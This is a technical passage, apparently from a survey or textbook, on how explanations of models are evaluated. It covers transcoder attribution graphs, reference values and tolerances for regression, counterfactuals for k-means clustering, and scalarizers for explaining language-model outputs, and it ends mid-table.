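Here a(ℓ) lists how active each feature is, JumpReLU sets activity below a threshold to zero, and the W matrices hold learned weights. ŷ(ℓ) is the transcoder's approximation of the MLP's output. A feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on feature activity, so that only a few features are active at once.

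Replacing every MLP with the transcoder produces a replacement model, which is a global surrogate. The researchers' largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easy cases. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it used different prompts, so the two figures aren't comparable. The paper concludes that poor imitation can't explain why it found no circuits of a certain type at that scale. That conclusion calls for caution because a surrogate can match the original's outputs and still work differently, as the credit card tree shows.

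Replacement is also harder in some layers than in others. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that image models' performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image.

Ameisen and colleagues explain a single output by building a local replacement model. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, this model keeps the attention patterns and normalisation values from the original model's run on that prompt and adds a correction at each layer for the transcoder's error. It is a local surrogate whose neighbourhood is a single input. Its output on that input matches the original's exactly, but this perfect fidelity is not evidence for the explanation, because the corrections guarantee it.

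### What the graph scores compute

The attribution graph for a prompt has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The weight of an edge is the source's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. Because attention and normalisation are frozen, the edges into a feature add up to its activity before the threshold. The full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

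Error nodes stand for what the transcoder failed to reproduce. They feed into other nodes, but nothing in the graph explains them. Two scores, as defined in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. Replacement is the fraction of the paths from the input tokens to the output that run entirely through features. Completeness is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged over nodes with more weight on those that influence the output more. Both scores use the absolute sizes of the edges, rescaled so that the inputs to each node sum to 1.

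Suppose an output gets 0.8 of its input from one feature and 0.2 from an error node, and the feature gets half its input from a token and half from another error node. The only path from token to output has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so replacement is 0.4. For completeness, the output has an influence of 1 and the feature 0.8, which gives

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.67

Completeness is higher because it gives credit for the explained part of each step, even if the path leads back to an error.

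For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reached about 0.95 and 0.8 on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

This use of "completeness" again differs from the Singh framework's. Completeness here measures how much of the local replacement model's computation passes through readable parts. Neither score compares that computation with the original model's. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues, the graph primarily explains the replacement model.

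The scores also don't measure what the graphs miss by freezing attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

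### Testing the steps

Researchers can test the explanation with the method that distinguished the two lenders, by changing an intermediate step in the original model. If a graph shows that the model uses a "Texas" feature to find a state capital, they can suppress that feature, add a "California" feature and check whether the model answers "Sacramento".

Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and recorded the effect on later features. The influence shown in the graph and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over more layers.

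Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. With attention frozen, a direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to appear, because the experiment measures nearly the same weights that the researchers used to calculate the edge. The informative test is whether the effect reaches further features and the output. In their case studies, the researchers also usually changed several features together and chose the layer where the effect was largest.

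*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) later showed a specific way the substitute can go wrong. Olah trained transcoders on a network that computes absolute values. When one input recurred often in the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that memorised the answer for that input, although the original network treats it like any other. Penalising differences in how the transcoder and the original network respond to tiny input changes largely removed the problem in this small case.

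*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a clearer failure. The researchers built a network by hand to compute whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer compares the values in each pair, and its second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, yet none of its second-layer features was ever active. It had learned a lookup table that maps the inputs directly to the answer. But the original network can't produce the answer without its single second-layer neuron.

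This surrogate makes no input-output errors, so its graphs would have no error nodes, and replacement and completeness would both be 1. But its account of the steps is false. The researchers trace the failure to the activity penalty, which is light on shortcuts. A feature that writes with equal strength to N layers incurs only about √N times the penalty of a feature that writes to one, so reusing an early feature in four layers is penalized about as much as using two separate features.

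The researchers found signs of the same tendency in Gemma-2-2B, a real language model, when it recited the MIT software licence and reached the word "sell". Graphs from per-layer transcoders showed a general mechanism for lists of present-tense verbs, plus some memorisation. Graphs from a cross-layer transcoder showed almost pure memorisation. Weakening the verb features made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented, so the model probably does use those features. The researchers say they can't be sure which account is right, because nobody knows the steps the model actually takes.

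These surrogates also have no single right answer. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoders from separate training runs. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run. With a million features, only about 22,000 did, and these accounted for 13.7% of all activity. Most of the matched features corresponded closely to single neurons of the original model. The researchers also built a replacement from the model's own most active neurons plus a small trained correction. It matched the original's output probabilities better than the transcoders did but reproduced each layer's output less well, so these two kinds of fidelity can rank surrogates differently.

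Neuronpedia, a site that hosts attribution graphs, reports that several groups have re-implemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) only partly reproduced one of the best known, that a model writing a rhyming poem picks the rhyme before it starts the line. In open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, intervening at the expected place changed the output as the original study had reported, but none of the searches found the features for planned words that should have been there. The result also depended on the search method. One method found features tied to words the model was about to write, and another found features that looked like planning, so the same type of intervention could support either conclusion.

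## Numbers and clusters as the output to be explained

When a model's output is a label, a change to the input either changes the label or leaves it the same. A regression model outputs a number, such as a price or a flight delay, and almost any change to the input changes the number slightly. A clustering algorithm outputs a group, but no one has supplied correct labels for the groups, and changing one input can alter the groups. For both regression and clustering, a tester has to decide what counts as a change in the output before scoring an explanation.

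### The reference value

Suppose a model prices houses, in thousands of dollars, at 2 × size + 50 × rooms. A house with a size of 100 square metres and 2 rooms costs 200 + 100 = 300. How much of the price is due to its size depends on the house it is compared with:

| Reference house | Price | Difference from 300 | Due to size | Due to rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| size 50, 2 rooms | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
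| size 100, 1 room | 250 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| size 75, 2 rooms | 250 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| size 0, no rooms | 0 | 300 | 200 | 100 |

Every row is correct. Two of the reference houses cost 250 but lead to opposite explanations, so even stating a reference price doesn't determine the explanation. A price also has no natural reference value like the approval threshold of 20 for the lender's score.

Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) gave an early and detailed account of this problem in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*. They argue that the user should choose the reference value as part of the question, and that the contributions should add up to the difference between the output and that value, in the output's own units. They discourage applying explanation methods designed for classifiers to regression models without adapting them.

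Their main example is an auction in which the highest bid sets the price. One bidder offers 1,100 and another offers 900. Measured from zero, the Shapley values are 650 and 450, because either bidder alone would have brought in most of the money. If the seller would not have sold for less than 1,000, the useful question is who contributed the extra 100. Measured from 1,000, the Shapley values are 100 for the first bidder and 0 for the second.

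This adjustment works for methods that remove features, but not for LRP, which passes the output backwards through a network and uses no reference input. Subtracting 1,000 from the output changes only a constant in the last layer, so LRP's explanation stays almost the same. Letzgus and colleagues propose either retraining a copy of the network to predict the difference from the reference value, or restructuring the last layers so that the network computes exactly that difference through different intermediate steps.

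They tested both on five small data sets, using Shapley values as the standard. An error of 1 is what random contributions with the correct sum would get. The two simple alternatives were to subtract an equal share of the reference value from every contribution (shifting) or to shrink all contributions in proportion (scaling). These are the errors on four of the data sets for a reference value halfway between the model's output at zero and its highest output:

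| Data set | Shifting | Scaling | Retraining | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bid (artificial) | 4.94 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Friedman (artificial) | 3.58 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Diabetes | 2.84 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Boston house prices | 2.95 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

In the house example, scaling gives the wrong contributions. Measured from zero, size contributes 200 and the number of rooms contributes 100. Scaling these to add up to a difference of 100 gives 67 and 33. But the comparison is with a smaller house that has the same number of rooms, so size should contribute 100 and rooms 0.

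Retraining also explains a different network from the original, a weakness these errors don't capture. In an experiment on molecules, the original and retrained networks both predicted energies with an average error below 0.02 electronvolts. But when the researchers stretched one bond in a molecule, the original predicted a drop of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained network a drop of 2.46. An explanation of the retrained network's prediction could be sound for that network and wrong for the original.

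The choice of reference value can also reveal a fault. Letzgus and colleagues restructured a network that estimates age from photographs and examined its output for a baby in a hat. With a reference age of 10, the area around the eyes mattered most. As the reference age rose, the hat mattered more, perhaps because it resembled white hair. A tester who used only the lowest reference age could have missed this.

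### How much change counts

*Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models* (2021) points out that even tiny changes to the input can change a regression model's output, so the nearest counterfactual may be almost identical to the original input. For example, adding a hundredth of a square metre to the house raises its predicted price to 300.02, which doesn't help explain the original prediction.

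The user therefore has to specify a target range. *counterfactuals* (2023), a software package for the R language, accepts any interval and can return the most similar rows of data whose predictions fall inside it. *ComplAI* (2022) defines a band around the original prediction instead, and looks for the nearest input whose output falls outside

f(x) ± λσ

where σ is the standard deviation of the target and λ is a tolerance that the user sets. If house prices have a standard deviation of 40 and λ is 0.5, the band runs from 280 to 320, and the house must gain or lose just over 10 square metres. Doubling λ doubles the distance to the nearest counterfactual, although the model and the house are the same. Proximity scores are therefore comparable only at the same tolerance.

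The tolerance can also change which features appear in the explanation. If having a garage raises the price by 30, adding a garage is a valid counterfactual at a tolerance of 29 but not at 31. *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models* reports that results are very sensitive to such thresholds and proposes a smoother search objective.

Another option is to sort outputs into bins and treat each bin as a label. *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (2023) calls this naive. With a boundary at 300, moving from 299 to 301 would count as a change, but moving from 301 to 399 might not.

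*Counterfactual-Based Feature Importance for Explainable Regression of Manufacturing Production Quality Measure* (Alfeo and Cimino, 2024) avoids a fixed tolerance by comparing pairs of similar inputs with very different target values. The method copies one feature at a time from the second input into the first, and counts the feature as relevant if the prediction moves closer to the second input's prediction than to the first's. For example, one house might have a size of 100, 2 rooms and a predicted price of 300, and another a size of 110, 4 rooms and a predicted price of 420. Copying the size gives 320 and copying the number of rooms gives 400, so only the number of rooms is relevant. The test can miss features that jointly cause the difference. If three features each account for a third of it, none moves the prediction more than halfway, so all three look irrelevant.

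Rules also need a band. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the Anchors method, gives the usual definition of precision as the share of covered inputs whose output exactly matches the original's. Suppose the original house has a price of 300, and the rule covers houses with 2 rooms and sizes spread evenly from 90 to 110. Their prices run from 280 to 320 and almost none is exactly 300, so the rule's precision is about 0. If prices within 10 of 300 count as a match, precision is 50%, and within 20 it is 100%.

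Extending the rule to a size of 111 lowers its precision to 95% at a tolerance of 20. The rule could still pass a 95% threshold, although it fails for every house larger than 110. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021), whose rules also work for regression, requires the output to be stable at every point a rule covers, not just on average, so the rule would have to stop at 110.

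For regression, *Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests* (2021) replaces precision with 1 minus the average absolute error, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so it needs no band. This gives partial credit for near misses, but the score depends on the rescaling. If the tester divides by the range of prices, an average error of 10 scores 0.95 when prices span 200 and 0.99 when one mansion widens the span to 1,000.

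### Scores that depend on units

A classifier's probability always lies between 0 and 1, but the scale of a predicted price depends on its unit. Switching from thousands of dollars to dollars multiplies a removal score by 1,000 and a mean squared error by a million. Correlations don't change with the unit, but for the same reason they can't detect contributions that are all ten times too large.

Dividing by the size of the output removes the unit but not every arbitrary choice. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, keep the usual fidelity score for surrogate classifiers. For a surrogate regression model, they use

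fidelity = 1 − average of |a − b| / max(|a|, |b|)

where a is the original model's output and b is the surrogate's. If the original predicts 20 °C and the surrogate predicts 10 °C, fidelity is 0.5. The same two temperatures in kelvins, 293 and 283, give 0.97. If the outputs have opposite signs, such as 5 and −5, the score falls to −1.

Many researchers rescale the target before training. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), for example, standardises the targets of its three regression data sets (bike rentals, house prices and wine quality). This makes scores from different data sets easier to compare, but it also centres the targets on zero. The standardised price of an average house is therefore close to zero, and the fidelity formula above can give a very low score for a tiny error. If the original model outputs 0.01 and the surrogate outputs −0.01,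 fidelity is −1.

Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), in *BEExAI*, present a toolkit that evaluates attributions for both classification and regression. They also counted the metrics in five other toolkits:

| Toolkit | Metrics | Supports regression |
|---|---|---|
| Quantus | 37 | no |
| OpenXAI | 22 | no |
| BEExAI | 9 | yes |
| XAI-Bench | 5 | yes |
| Captum | 2 | yes |
| AIX360 | 2 | yes |

By this count, the two toolkits with the most metrics supported only classifiers. BEExAI adapts comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two other metrics to regression by ignoring the sign of the change in output. Removing an important feature should lower a classifier's confidence in the predicted label, but it can raise or lower a predicted price. For example, suppose replacing the room count with a baseline of 2 lowers the predicted price of a 3-room house by 50 and raises that of a 1-room house by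 50. The average change is 0 if the signs are kept and 50 if they are ignored.

BEExAI also ranks features by the absolute size of their attributions. This suits a removal test, but it hides sign errors. An explanation that gives an extra room an attribution of −50 instead of +50 produces the same ranking and gets the same comprehensiveness score.

Sithakoul and colleagues rescale regression targets to run from 0 to 1. On a data set of 43,152 diamonds, they replaced the top 30% of features with zero. For a neural network, comprehensiveness was 0.110 with a sampling version of Shapley values and 0.101 with LIME. For XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, the scores were 0.199 and 0.197. The choice of model affected the score far more than the choice of explanation method, even though both models predicted the target very well. A higher score for one model doesn't show that its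 explanations are more faithful than another's, because the same removal can change one model's output more.

### A benchmark made from flight delays

Removal tests check an explanation only indirectly. In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025) instead try to provide correct attributions to compare explanations against. They sorted records of about 7.6 million European flights from 2019 into six clusters. From each cluster they took 300 flights and made 100 altered copies of each, for 180,000 artificial flights in total. They gave each copy a random delay within its cluster's range and trained XGBoost to predict the delays.

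The standard for comparison comes from case-based reasoning, which predicts an outcome from similar past cases. Their version, AddCBR, averages the delays of the three most similar flights, using XGBoost's overall importance weights to measure similarity. It then divides the prediction ŷ among the features:

contribution of feature j = ŷ × xⱼωⱼ / Σ xₖωₖ

where xⱼ is the feature's value and ωⱼ its weight. AddCBR's predictions never differed from XGBoost's by more than 1.22 minutes, which Islam and colleagues treat as negligible.

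By this standard, SHAP did better than LIME. Its five most important features were the same as AddCBR's, though in a different order, while LIME shared three. On a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, however, the averages were 0.852 and 0.844. The researchers also multiplied feature values by between 2 and 6 and recorded the change in XGBoost's prediction:

| Method | Average change, top five features | Average change, bottom five features |
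|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| LIME | 20.8% | 18.2% |

These figures are for features ranked over all the clusters together. Within single clusters, the two methods were much closer, and in one cluster LIME separated important from unimportant features better than SHAP did.

Agreement with AddCBR is weak evidence of soundness, because two models can make nearly the same predictions for different reasons. The formula also depends on the units of the inputs. For the house priced at 300, equal weights would give about 294 to size and 6 to rooms, because 100 is a larger number than 2. With size in hundreds of square metres, they would give 100 to size and 200 to rooms. The true contributions, measured from zero, are 200 for size and 100 for rooms in either unit.

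AddCBR and SHAP also use different reference values. AddCBR's contributions add up to the whole prediction, so its reference value is zero, while SHAP's add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. A feature with an ordinary value can therefore get a large contribution from AddCBR and almost none from SHAP without either method being wrong.

Islam and colleagues' last metric compares the variation in a feature's values with the variation in its contributions, and similar variation counts as a good sign. AddCBR has an advantage on this metric because it calculates each contribution by multiplying the feature's value. The metric can also penalise a correct explanation when a model ignores a feature that varies widely, because that feature's contribution should be 0 every time and so shouldn't vary.

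### Clusters have arbitrary names

Clustering sorts data into groups of similar items without using labels. The most common algorithm, k-means, represents each of k clusters by its centre, the average of its members. It starts with k centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, recalculates the centres, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

With two clusters, k-means groups the points 0, 1, 9 and 10 into {0, 1} and {9, 10}. One run may label the first group A and the second B, and the next run may swap the labels. A metric that counts changed labels would then count all four points as moved, although the grouping is the same. Comparing the two runs' explanations of "cluster A" would be just as misleading, because they describe different groups.

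A tester can match cluster names between runs by pairing the clusters that share the most points, or can ignore the names and compare pairs of points. The four points form six pairs. Both runs put the same two pairs together and keep the other four apart, so they agree completely. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects this pairwise agreement for chance, so identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. If a third run grouped 0, 1 and 9 together and left 10 alone, it would agree with the first run on three of the six pairs, and the ARI between them would be 0.

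*Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (Fawley and de Amorim, 2026) uses the adjusted Rand index (ARI) to compare clusters with known categories. For k-means, the ARI was 0.620 on measurements of three iris species but only 0.028 on wholesale customers from three regions. Customers can fall into real spending groups unrelated to region, so the low score doesn't mean the clustering was wrong.

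### Freezing the clusters or refitting them

A point's cluster also depends on the other points. If the 10 in the example becomes 100, the best grouping is {0, 1, 9} and {100}, so the 9 changes clusters even though its own value is the same. A test that alters only the 9 would not reveal this cause.

Most explanation methods avoid the problem by keeping the cluster centres fixed. The clustering then works like a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest centre, so the usual tests apply. This suits explaining how a company assigns a new customer to an existing group, but explaining why those groups formed requires refitting the clusters to the changed data.

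The two approaches can disagree about the same counterfactual. Suppose a tester moves the point 1 to 5.05. With frozen centres, it crosses the boundary at 5 and joins the right-hand cluster. If the tester refits the clusters to 0, 5.05, 9 and 10, the best grouping is {0, 5.05} and {9, 10}, so the point stays in the left-hand cluster. But if k-means starts from the old centres, it settles on {0} and {5.05, 9, 10}. A validity score after refitting therefore depends on the starting centres as well as the explanation.

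### Networks and trees that describe clusters

Frozen clusters can be turned into a neural network without any training. Letzgus and colleagues describe "neuralization", which converts other kinds of model into networks that compute the same function, and mention clustering as one use. With k-means, the evidence that a point x belongs to cluster c can be written as

evidence(c) = smallest value, over all other clusters k, of |x − mₖ|² − |x − m_c|²

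where m is a cluster's centre. The x² terms cancel, leaving one simple linear formula for each rival cluster, and the network takes the smallest result. For the point 1, the evidence for the left-hand cluster is 8.5² − 0.5² = 72, and at the boundary it is 0. The cluster label thus becomes a number with a natural reference value, and an attribution method can divide it among the features. The result still explains only the frozen assignment.

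A decision tree can describe all the clusters at once. *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering* (Vardakas, Pitoura and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to build such a tree. Indirect methods run k-means first and train a tree to predict its clusters, like the surrogate trees discussed earlier. Direct methods build the tree and the clusters together, for example by choosing splits that produce compact groups. A tree built directly needs no fidelity score because it has no separate model to imitate.

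Describing clusters with simple splits can make them less compact. Compactness is usually measured by the k-means cost, the sum of squared distances from each point to its cluster's centre. Take six points on a plane: (0,0), (3,0), (0,3), (5,5), (2,5) and (5,2). The best two clusters contain the first three points and the last three, with a cost of 24. No single split on one coordinate separates them. The split with the lowest cost, "first coordinate below 1", puts (3,0) in the wrong group and raises the cost to 29.25, an increase of 22%. Its fidelity to k-means is 5 out of 6.

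Every misplaced point lowers fidelity by the same amount, but one that is about equally close to both centres barely raises the cost. Adding a second split, "second coordinate below 1", reproduces the original clusters exactly, but one of them then needs two separate descriptions.

### Counterfactuals between clusters

Vardakas and colleagues also developed CFCLUST, which finds the smallest change that takes a point to the boundary of another cluster. For k-means, the counterfactual z must satisfy

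|z − mₛ|² = |z − mₜ|² + ε|mₜ − mₛ|²

where mₛ is the centre of the point's current cluster and mₜ that of the target cluster. Setting ε to 0 places z on the boundary, and a larger value moves it further into the target cluster. For the point 1 in the earlier example, z is 5 when ε is 0 and 5.45 when ε is 0.1. Users can also specify features that must not change.

The researchers compared CFCLUST with two methods for classifiers, applied to a classifier with the same boundary. CFCLUST's counterfactuals were closer to the original points, and each took less than a thousandth of a second to compute. One of the other methods took up to 12 minutes. The shorter distances are unsurprising, since CFCLUST solves for the minimum distance exactly.

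With more than two clusters, the boundary between two centres may lie inside a third cluster. If the centres are 0.5, 5 and 9.5, the point halfway between the outer two is 5, the centre of the middle cluster. A counterfactual meant to reach the cluster centred at 9.5 must pass 7.25, the midpoint between 5 and 9.5. Fawley and de Amorim's method, VoICE, therefore searches the target cluster's whole region.

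On the three data sets with two clusters, CFCLUST always reached the intended cluster. On the other seven, it did so 68.8% to 85.9% of the time. Its pooled success rate was 80.6%, but 96% of the comparisons came from one very large data set. VoICE searches only inside the target region, so its 100% score on every data set follows from its design and is not a test of it. Both methods' scores assume that the cluster centres stay fixed.

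VoICE doesn't always find a counterfactual when some features are locked. Fawley and de Amorim tested a version that changes as few features as possible. On the iris data, it found a counterfactual in all cases when all four features were free to change, but in only 24.0% of cases when a random 75% were locked, leaving one free. With the same share locked on a breast cancer data set with 30 features and two clusters, it succeeded in 88.7% of cases. In the Singh framework, these are differences in completeness, and they depend heavily on how many features remain free.

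VoICE can also give some features more weight when measuring distance. The weights move the centres, so the same point may start in a different cluster, and Fawley and de Amorim caution that comparing weighted with unweighted results compares two whole systems rather than two explanation methods. Weighting also changes the scale of the k-means objective. On five data sets with many yes-or-no features, the weighted objective fell almost to zero even though the clusters weren't close to perfect. This happened because the weights were concentrated on very few features, so the distance left out nearly all the differences between points.

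*Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models* (2024) presents a more general method that works with any clustering model. It replaces the cluster label with a graded score, so the search can measure progress before the label changes. In one example, a customer wants to know how to get a premium membership. If the company later refits its clusters, advice that was valid when given may fail, as happened with the point that moved to 5.05. A tester can check this by refitting the clusters from several starting points with the customer's new data, matching the cluster names each time, and counting how often the customer ends up in the premium group.

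## Generated text as the output to be explained

When a language model answers a question or summarises an article, its output is a text rather than a label or a number. The model writes one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. For a prompt x, the probability of a whole reply with tokens y₁ to yₗ is therefore

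p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₗ | x, y₁, …, yₗ₋₁)

Each step of text generation is a classification with the vocabulary as its labels, so a tester can explain any single token with methods made for classifiers. But a 100-token reply then needs 100 explanations, many of which would be pointless. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, list 17 problems with explaining generated text. One is that a word such as "the" often depends on nothing in particular earlier in the text, so any explanation of it can pass a faithfulness test without being informative. They suggest asking people to choose tokens worth explaining.

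Most later methods explain more text at once, either the whole reply or a sentence the user picks. If a prompt gives a city's age and population, and the reply has a sentence on each, both facts matter to the whole reply, but only the population matters to the sentence about population.

### Turning a reply into a number

Removal tests measure how a number rises or falls, so using them on generated text requires turning the text into a number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "scalarizer" for a function that does this, and compares several scalarizers of three kinds.

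One kind of test uses the probability of the original reply. The tester gives the model the changed prompt followed by the original reply, and reads the probability the model assigns to each token of that reply. The model doesn't generate any new text in this procedure, which is called teacher forcing. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

The other two kinds of scalarizer need only text. The model writes a new reply to the changed prompt, and a second program compares it with the original reply. A similarity scalarizer measures how alike the two texts are, usually with embeddings. An entailment scalarizer uses another model to judge whether one text follows from the other.

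These measures can disagree even about a simple removal. Suppose the prompt is "Answer in one word. What is the capital of France?" and the reply is "Paris." When the tester removes the first sentence, the model replies "The capital is Paris." and the probability of replying "Paris." falls from 0.9 to 0.05. The disagreement appears even with a crude similarity score, the share of distinct words that the two replies have in common.

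| Scalarizer | Full prompt | First sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "Paris." | −0.1 | −3.0 |
| Share of words in common | 1 | 0.25 |
| Same answer, as judged by another model | 1 | 1 |

The instruction looks very important on the first two measures and irrelevant on the third. Both results are correct, because the instruction explains why the reply was one word long but not why it was Paris rather than Lyon. As with the reference house in regression, an explanation is incomplete without the question it answers.

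Word overlap can also make a change in meaning look smaller than a change in wording. If the original reply is "The capital is Paris.", then "The capital is Lyon." shares three of five distinct words and scores 0.6, while the correct reply "Paris." scores only 0.25. Embeddings reduce this problem but, as with counterfactual texts, may still place opposite statements close together. Entailment depends on direction. "Paris, a city on the Seine, is the capital" implies that the capital is Paris, but the reverse doesn't hold, so the added detail counts as a change in only one direction. Monteiro Paes and colleagues check whether the new reply follows from the original, and optionally the reverse.

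None of these scores comes with a threshold for a meaningful change. Amara and colleagues listed the lack of a threshold as a separate challenge, and scalarizers haven't solved it.

### Length

Long replies have tiny probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a reply of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens about 0.00003. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore average the logarithms:

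S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This gives −0.105 for both replies. But averaging dilutes a change to a single token. If removing a fact makes "Paris" 100 times less likely and doesn't change the probabilities of the other tokens, the score falls by 4.6 for a one-token reply and by 0.046 for a 100-token reply. Dividing by length doesn't affect the ranking of prompt sentences for a single reply, but it makes scores for different replies hard to compare.

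*ContextCite* (2024) converts the probability p of the whole reply to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model better. It removes random sets of sentences from the context (the material supplied with the question) and fits a linear surrogate to the results, much as LIME does. In one example, it used 32 altered versions of a context with 98 sentences.

Amara and colleagues also list the splitting of words into several tokens as a problem. Later methods have largely avoided it by scoring larger units. Monteiro Paes and colleagues start with sentences, then divide a few of the most important into phrases or words, which also limits how many times the model has to run.

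### Whether the scalarizers agree

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested their scalarizers on summaries and question answering with three models. For one summarising model, they removed the tokens that each explanation ranked highest and measured the effect with three scalarizers: log-probability, BERTScore (matching each token with the most similar one in the other text) and BARTScore (using another model's probability of producing the original reply from the new one). On the log-probability and BARTScore tests, explanations generally scored best when they were produced with the scalarizer used in the test. A good score therefore partly reflects that the explanation and the test define change in the same way.

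Explanations based on log-probability did well on all three tests, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend that scalarizer when probabilities are available. Among the scalarizers that need only text, BERTScore came closest to log-probability. But when 88 machine-learning practitioners compared explanations of news summaries, significantly more judged BERTScore's the more faithful. The researchers acknowledge that this measures perception and not necessarily fidelity.

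### Sampling

Most chatbots pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Someone who removes a sentence from the prompt and gets a different reply can't be sure that the removal caused the difference. Amara and colleagues knew of no earlier work on how this randomness affects explanations.

The randomness also breaks a guarantee of Shapley values. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, measure the payoff of a set of prompt parts by how similar the resulting reply is to the reply to the full prompt. With two parts, a and b, the values are

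φ(a) = ½[v(a) − v(∅)] + ½[v(a,b) − v(b)]

φ(b) = ½[v(b) − v(∅)] + ½[v(a,b) − v(a)]

The two values should add up to v(a,b) − v(∅), because v(a) and v(b) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. But if the model runs separately each time, v(a) might be 0.8 in the first line and 0.4 in the second, which makes the total 0.2 too high. Naudot and colleagues solve this by storing each result and reusing it.

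Storing results restores the sum but doesn't remove the noise. If the stored value of v(a) is 0.8 instead of 0.4, φ(a) is 0.2 higher and φ(b) is 0.2 lower, but their total is still correct. Averaging several runs for each set would reduce the error but would take more computation.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) runs each prompt 500 times when it uses sampling and explains the most frequent reply. This works for short answers. But if the most likely token at each step has a probability of 0.7, a 20-token reply made of those tokens has a probability of only 0.0008. It would probably not appear in 500 runs, and the "most frequent" reply might be one that happened to occur twice. Teacher forcing avoids new sampling after each removal, but it still explains only one of the replies the model could have given. Amara and colleagues had hoped for explanations of the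 whole probability distribution, which these repairs don't provide.

### A sentence-level test for closed models

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, adapt sufficiency and comprehensiveness to models that return only text. Let x be the prompt, x_S the prompt sentences that an explanation selects, and y_T the output sentence under study. Then

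sufficiency = F(LLM(x_S), y_T)

comprehensiveness = F(LLM(x without x_S), y_T)

gap = sufficiency − comprehensiveness

where LLM(·) is a newly generated reply and F measures how far it retains the original sentence. Here high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good, the reverse of the ERASER formulas, because the scores measure what survives rather than what is lost.

The researchers use three versions of F. The entailment version asks whether the new reply implies the original sentence. The cosine version compares the original sentence with each sentence of the new reply and keeps the highest similarity. The third version uses teacher forcing. If L is the log-probability of the original sentence,

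F(x′) = [L(x′) − L(no prompt)] / [L(x) − L(no prompt)]

with results outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearer end. If L is −2 with the full prompt, −12 with none and −7 with the selected sentences, F is 0.5.

The paper's own method, ESCI, trains a small network on 20,000 prompts and replies to score how well prompt sentences fit output sentences, then trains a second network to select the sentences that matter. After that, it doesn't need access to the language model, whereas LIME needs up to 1,000 new replies for every prompt.

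The researchers tested the explanations on short biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. The table gives the gap for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. String matching selects facts that share words with the output sentence. The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, to rate each fact's importance.

| Source of the explanation | Gap, entailment | Gap, cosine | Gap, log-probability |
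|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 0.289 | −0.065 | 0.014 |
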